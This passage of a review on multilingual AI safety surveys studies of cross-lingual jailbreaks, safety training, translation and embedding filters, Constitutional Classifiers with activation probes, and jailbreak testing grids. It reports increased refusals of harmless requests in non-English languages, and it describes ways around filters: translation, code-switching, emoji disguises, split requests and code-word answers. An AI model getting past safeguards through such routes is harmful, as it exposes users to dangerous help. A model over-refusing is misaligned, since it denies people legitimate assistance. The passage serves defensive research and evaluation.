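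With the multilingual prompt, OpenChat still complied with 33 of 100 AdvBench requests in Greek. The prompt also made Mistral somewhat less useful, lowering its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on ordinary requests from 29.6% to 25.2%. Li, Xu and colleagues also tested Italian and Arabic, which were absent from training, and describe the transfer as strong.

More multilingual data can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three smaller models on these answers and tested them on MultiJail. Gemma-2-2B's jailbreak success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's went from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that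 this change could easily be chance.

Gemma's rate rose by 14 points in high-resource languages and 18 in low-resource ones, so the damage extended beyond languages missing from the training data.

The researchers suspect that the teacher's more elaborate answers caused the harm. An automatic judge classed 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at length. From these, a small model may learn to discuss dangerous subjects without learning the limits that o1-mini keeps to. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, jailbreak success fell for two of the three models. They also suggest that narrow fine-tuning made the models forget some of their earlier safety training, which would explain why the harm spread so widely.

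The prompts probably did not cause the poor result. Qin and colleagues used harmful prompts from the same collection, and ordinary fine-tuning on them lowered Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate from 21.2% to 8.5%. The quality of the answers seems to matter more than the number of examples. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a similar result in Hindi, where 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

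Reported gains also need independent checks. Lemofouet and colleagues describe MPO, a preference-training method, as consistently better than standard methods at improving safety across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with MPO and found an average attack success rate of 3.9% outside English, compared with 3.3% for the original model. The original rate was already low, which left little room for improvement, but the test showed no benefit.

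### The cost to harmless requests

Safety training can carry over to other languages as excessive caution. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Olmo's refusals of harmless requests rose sharply in other languages after fine-tuning, while the English rate stayed at 10.3%, so an English-only test would have missed the increase. Preference training lowered the average in other languages from 28.4% to 19.8%, still about twice the English rate.

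Other models recovered better. Llama refused 4.5% of harmless non-English requests before fine-tuning, 14.1% after it, and 5.3% after preference training. Apertus finished at 6.3%, down from 10.3% at the start. These averages combine trained and held-out languages, so we can't tell from them whether refusals were as selective in the held-out languages as in the trained ones.

Yoon and colleagues measured how much existing safety training reduces models' usefulness in English and five other languages. The reduction was larger in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of these cases the training also provided less protection. People who use those languages can therefore get a model that is both less helpful and less safe.

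Training can also weaken a model's general abilities. After both stages of training in *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama's score on a school maths test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. The distillation study found losses of roughly 5 to 8 points on the same test. Qin and colleagues' method left Llama-3-8B's score on a multilingual knowledge test unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it from 48.2% to 17.7%. A drop that large would make the model useless to a Swahili speaker, even if few harmful requests got through.

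### Damage crosses languages too

Training can also remove refusals, and this effect spreads between languages. According to Upadhayay and Behzadan, Poppi and colleagues (2024) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakened safety in several others. Upadhayay and Behzadan's own experiments suggest that harmless data can also weaken safety if it teaches the model a new language. A developer who adapts a safety-tuned model to a local language should therefore retest its safety in both English and that language.

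This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that removing one refusal direction disables refusals in many languages. Protection may not spread as easily as damage, however, because strengthening a shared mechanism might help only in languages where the model detects the harm.

### An experiment that could separate the two views

Most of these studies test whether safety training in some languages improves safety in others. To decide between the generalization view and the separate-threat view, researchers also need to test whether multilingual safety training protects against other unusual inputs, and whether training on those inputs protects against cross-lingual attacks.

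Suppose researchers train three copies of one model on 10,000 safety examples each. The first copy gets plain English requests, the second gets English requests in many styles and formats, and the third gets plain requests in 20 languages. They then test all three on languages and styles absent from all the training sets, pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, and check separately whether the models understand the requests. If varied English protects the model in Swahili about as well as training in 20 other languages does, that would strongly support the generalization view. If varied English helps only with new styles and multilingual data helps only with new languages, the two problems need different remedies, even if they have a common cause.

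Comparing training on different sets of languages requires equal numbers of examples. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compares training on 12 languages, on six high-resource ones, on English alone and on everything except English. It starts from models whose refusals had already been removed, which makes it easier to attribute any new refusals to the training. But the 12-language version uses 34,668 examples and the English one 2,889, so if the 12-language version does better, the reason could be the variety of languages or having twelve times as much data.

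*How I Aligned Your Model* cannot settle the question either. It tested jailbreak wrappers (instructions placed around a request to get past refusals), but the training data also contained wrapped requests, so the wrappers were not a new kind of input.

Yang and colleagues came closer by testing their models, again safety-trained in English, Chinese and Korean, on requests that used emojis. In some requests, the emojis stayed close in meaning to the original words, while in others the model had to work out an indirect meaning.

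| Requests | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis close in meaning | 29% | 4% | 3% |
| Emojis with indirect meaning | 33% | 10% | 11% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked much better against emojis than against Swahili, where it left attack success rates of 38% and 51%. LASA closed most of the Swahili gap but did no better than ordinary fine-tuning against emojis. However, ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well against Thai as against emojis, so the difference is not simply between languages and other disguises. It may depend on how easily the model recovers a request's meaning. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on indirect emojis to the several steps of reasoning the model needs to find the harm.

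The emoji test used only harmful requests, so the models may have become wary of emojis in general. The researchers also did not train a model on varied English alone and test it in Swahili, which is the comparison a developer without Swahili data would most want to see.

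## Can filters, translation and testing close the gap?

A developer can also leave the model's training unchanged and add a filter that checks requests, answers or both. One filter can protect several models, but it may share their weakness in Swahili if it was also trained mostly on English.

### Translating a prompt before checking it

The simplest way to use an English filter on a Swahili prompt is to translate the prompt first. A program identifies the language, translates the prompt into English and gives the translation to the filter. If the filter doesn't flag it, the model receives the original prompt and answers in Swahili. The developer can check the answer the same way.

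To score their tests, Ifebi and colleagues translated models' answers into English before running the automatic classifier WildGuard, which is less reliable in other languages. According to *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Bell and colleagues found that translating first detects toxic text better than using a classifier that reads the original language, especially for low-resource languages. Jailbreaks may be harder to detect this way than insults, which often remain recognizable in a rough translation, because the harm in a request can depend on a single word.

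Language identification can fail on code-switched prompts, which mix languages. If most of the words are English, a program that assigns one language to the whole text could label it English and skip the translation. Hindi written in Latin letters could also confuse a program that expects Hindi script. Ifebi and colleagues discarded a model's answer when their language-identification program was less than 30% confident about it, but a filter can't discard a user's question so easily.

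Translation can also remove a request's harmful meaning, as happened when MultiJail's question about hot-wiring a car was translated from English. The filter would then approve a harmless English sentence, while the model would read and understand the harmful original. This method is safe only if the translator understands the language at least as well as the model does, which is an instance of the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues call for.

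One remedy is to give the model the English translation instead of the original. The filter and the model would then receive the same text, so any harmful content the translation dropped would never reach the model. But ordinary users would sometimes get answers to questions they didn't ask, as with the Tigrinya translation that turned antibiotics into insecticides. Software avoids this tradeoff when it converts an unusual character encoding because it can recover the original text exactly, but no translation from Tigrinya into English is that exact.

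A developer could check each translation before relying on it. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in four Indian languages, compared 210 English prompts with their machine translations. It used a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, whatever the language. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity ranged from 0.84 for Hindi to 0.88 for Bengali. This is good evidence that most of the translations kept their general meaning, but one wrong word can make a long harmful request harmless while barely changing its score.

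### Comparing prompts with known attacks

The semantic-codebook study avoids translation altogether by comparing embeddings. Its fixed list, or codebook, holds 13,811 unsafe English prompts, and each embedding has 1,024 numbers. For a new prompt x in any language, the filter finds the closest match:

s(x) = the largest value of f(x) · c for any c in the codebook

Here f(x) is the embedding of the new prompt and c is the embedding of a listed prompt. Every embedding has length one, so the product is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The filter blocks the prompt if s(x) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.66, one of the settings in the study, it would block an Arabic prompt whose closest English match scores 0.70.

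The researchers tested the filter in English and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows two measures for each of four test sets. The first is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (guessing would give 50%). The second is the share of unsafe prompts the filter catches with its threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe ones.

| Test set | Ranked correctly, English | Ranked correctly, translated | Caught, English | Caught, translated |
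|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the same source as the codebook | 83% | 77–81% | 26% | 20–23% |
| Other prompt injections, mostly in standard forms | 99% | 85–88% | 92% | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench, more varied harmful requests | 62% | 66–70% | 23% | 14–21% |
| Aegis 2.0, the most varied unsafe content | 62% | 59–63% | 3% | 5–6% |

The kind of prompt affects the filter's performance far more than the language does. In English, the filter caught 92% of unsafe prompts in the second set but only 3% in the fourth. It still caught at least 78% of the second set when the prompts were translated, and it did slightly better on the fourth set in translation than in English. The filter fails when attacks shift from standard to unfamiliar ones, which fits the generalization view. But none of the four languages is low-resource. The embedding model might place a Yoruba prompt much less accurately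 than a Russian one, in which case language would matter too.

The study also tested the filter in front of three models: a Qwen model, a Llama model and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. On average, it reduced successful jailbreaks by 96% on the first test set, 50% on the second, 44% on the third and 19% on the fourth. The 96% reduction is hard to reconcile with the strict threshold, which caught only about a quarter of the unsafe prompts in that set. Elsewhere in the paper, the full codebook caught 98% of them in English but also flagged 80% of the harmless prompts. If the 96% reduction came from a similar threshold, the filter would block so many harmless prompts that it would be useless in practice.

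Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a product with many users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful. A filter that blocks 80% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones would block 80 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones. If it caught only 5% of the harmful prompts, as on the fourth test set, it would block 5 harmful prompts and the same 999 harmless ones.

### Classifiers trained on altered examples

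A developer can train a classifier to recognize harm in many forms instead of comparing prompts with a list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples that fit the rules. The researchers then altered the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, adding known jailbreak techniques, or combining these changes. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to score each answer as the protected model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

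This method treats translation as one of many ways to alter a request, in line with the generalization view. The researchers tested it on 5,681 attempted jailbreaks that used techniques that were not among the alterations used in training. The classifiers and the model together blocked 95% of them, while the model alone blocked 14%. The classifiers generally improved when training included more kinds of alteration.

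These results support training on varied examples, but they don't settle the question about language. Translation was one of the alterations used in training, so a test made only of new techniques can't show how well the classifiers handle translation. A more direct test would leave all translations out of training and then measure detection in Yoruba.

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier version. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got detailed answers to all ten of the forbidden questions. The two main strategies in the most successful reports were rewording a question to sound harmless and drawing out very long answers, neither of which depends on changing language. This is only weak evidence that translation doesn't work, because the participants may have found it easier to exploit how the researchers scored answers. The version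 they attacked was also too cautious to release, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system, developed after attackers got around the old one. Some split a harmful request into pieces, and others told the model to answer in code words that the answer classifier couldn't interpret by itself. The new classifier therefore reads the answer together with the request. This should also help when someone asks a harmful question in English and wants the answer in Zulu, because the classifier also reads the English question.

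Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so the system works in two stages:

1. A simple probe reads the protected model's own activations during every conversation.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model checks the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores.

The probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage. The whole system costs about a fortieth as much to run as an earlier version that used a large classifier on everything. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

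In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But in their own side-by-side comparison, the previous design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement doesn't come from the new design.

The probe has an advantage in other languages because it reads the activations of the model it protects, so it can use whatever information the model has extracted from the text. A separate filter may process Swahili less well than the model does. But if the model barely represents the harm in a request, as Ifebi and colleagues found for Guaraní in small models, the probe has little to detect. The second stage can't make up for this, because it only checks conversations that the probe flags. Cunningham and colleagues' best probe read every layer of the model, and probes that read fewer layers did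 worse. Reading every layer may matter even more for low-resource languages if the signal of harm is present in the middle layers and then fades.

A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a serious problem in one language. If 0.1% of conversations are in Swahili and the system wrongly blocks a fifth of them, this adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, so a system with a 0.05% average could still have this problem. A developer would have to measure missed attacks and false alarms separately in each language to rule it out.

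The classifiers also cover only a narrow range of harm. A classifier built to detect weapons information won't protect a Swahili speaker who asks about self-harm, or stop someone who wants help with fraud. Developers can write new rules for other subjects, but ordinary questions on those subjects are often much more similar to harmful ones, which makes false alarms harder to avoid.

### How many combinations need testing?

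A full grid tests every language with every technique. Ifebi and colleagues' Minionese test set has 385 pairs of prompts and four kinds of manipulation, so it needs 55,440 prompts to cover 18 languages. The same design would need 243,320 prompts for the 79 languages in Welo Data's study, and repeating each prompt ten times, as Zhang, Patel and colleagues did, would take more than 2.4 million answers per model. With 17 kinds of manipulation instead of four, even one attempt at each prompt in those 79 languages would take more than a million answers.

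Machines can produce and score these answers cheaply, but people have to check whether the scores are right. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, ran the best example of this, a joint exercise that the Frontier Model Forum also describes. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the exercise tested two open models of the time, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Experts in each language reviewed both the answers and an automatic grader's decisions.

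The automatic results looked fairly similar across languages, but the experts found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Without the experts, the institutes might have concluded that the models were about equally safe in most languages. Human review also had limits, because some languages had few reviewers, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as an acceptable answer even within one language. Singapore AISI recommends agreeing on more detailed scoring rules in advance.

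Doing this for a full grid would be very hard. If a reviewer could check 60 answers an hour, the 3,080 answers for one language would take about 51 hours. Checking 79 languages would take more than 4,000 hours for a single model, and developers release new models every few months.

The network has continued this work. The multilingual test was the second of three joint exercises, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The third looked for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks in AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise Agentic Testing Evaluation Report* still lists a common approach to multilingual safety testing as one of its aims.

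### Sampling across many kinds of attack

FAR.AI, a US non-profit that researches AI safety, samples combinations instead of testing them all. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set out its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers help with weapons of mass harm and with cyberattacks. The standard lists 67 techniques. It groups translation with encodings among the 17 that transform a request, and it recommends testing with multilingual prompts. Its advice on filters is less complete, since it calls for them to handle Base64 and another simple encoding but doesn't mention other languages.

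The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of them at random and had an experienced tester design another 500. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests per subject, tested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran only those that passed both rounds on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

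In tests in July 2026, the random sample contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's smaller set contained 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The subjects in which random attacks worked best were nearly always those in which the expert's did too (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Random sampling was therefore a good way to find where a model was weak, but it greatly understated how easily a skilled attacker could exploit the weakness.

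Sampling may also work for languages, depending on how languages and techniques combine. If each technique reduced safety by about the same amount in every language, a tester could try plain translation in all 79 languages and the other three techniques in just one. The tester would then need to test only 82 combinations instead of 316 and could predict the rest. The generalization view doesn't require effects this regular, but sampling works better the more regular they are.

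The success of an attack can vary irregularly across languages. Ifebi and colleagues found that changing the script got 98% of Korean prompts past the refusals of Aya-Expanse-8B, an open multilingual model, but no Yoruba ones. Testing the attack only in Yoruba would have made it look harmless. The most vulnerable language can also differ between models. Mondal and colleagues rewrote 300 harmful requests in six persuasive styles and four languages, for a total of 7,200 prompts. Attacks worked best in Bengali on Sarvam-M and Gemma3-4B, in Marathi on Qwen3-8B and in Hindi on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers warn that low rates may reflect poor language skills rather than better safety. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, trained mainly on Hindi and English, gave harmful answers to 68% of the Hindi prompts but only 26% of the Bengali ones.

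These results and the separate-threat view both support testing the full grid. Zhang, Patel and colleagues provide evidence for sampling instead, since they could predict fairly well which replies would be safe in a language they had left out. But they tested only plain translations, so their result doesn't show whether the same would work for transliteration or code-switching.

A compromise is to test every combination briefly and then concentrate on the worst, as FAR.AI does. Trying 50 harmful prompts and their harmless twins in each of the 316 combinations, then running the full set of 385 pairs on the 40 that look weakest, would take 62,400 prompts, about a quarter of the full grid. If a model fails on 10% of harmful prompts in some combination, and failures are independent, 50 prompts will reveal at least one failure more than 99% of the time. If it fails on only 1%, they will reveal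 none about 60% of the time. The short test is therefore good at finding large gaps, but passing it is weak evidence that a patient attacker will find nothing.

The right sample also depends on whom the test is meant to protect. A security tester can choose languages that differ in script, family and amount of training data, and add ciphers and unusual English. A company with many customers in Bangladesh should test Bengali thoroughly, even if the model has already done well in a similar language, because the company is responsible for how its product works for them.

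*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. This is plausible for Base64, since a filter can decode it exactly. For translation, the defence is only as good as the filter's understanding of the language. FAR.AI's threshold is also designed for attackers who want a reusable method, so a model could pass and still have a large language gap. Even GPT-4's 53% failure rate in Zulu in 2023 would not reach the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak.
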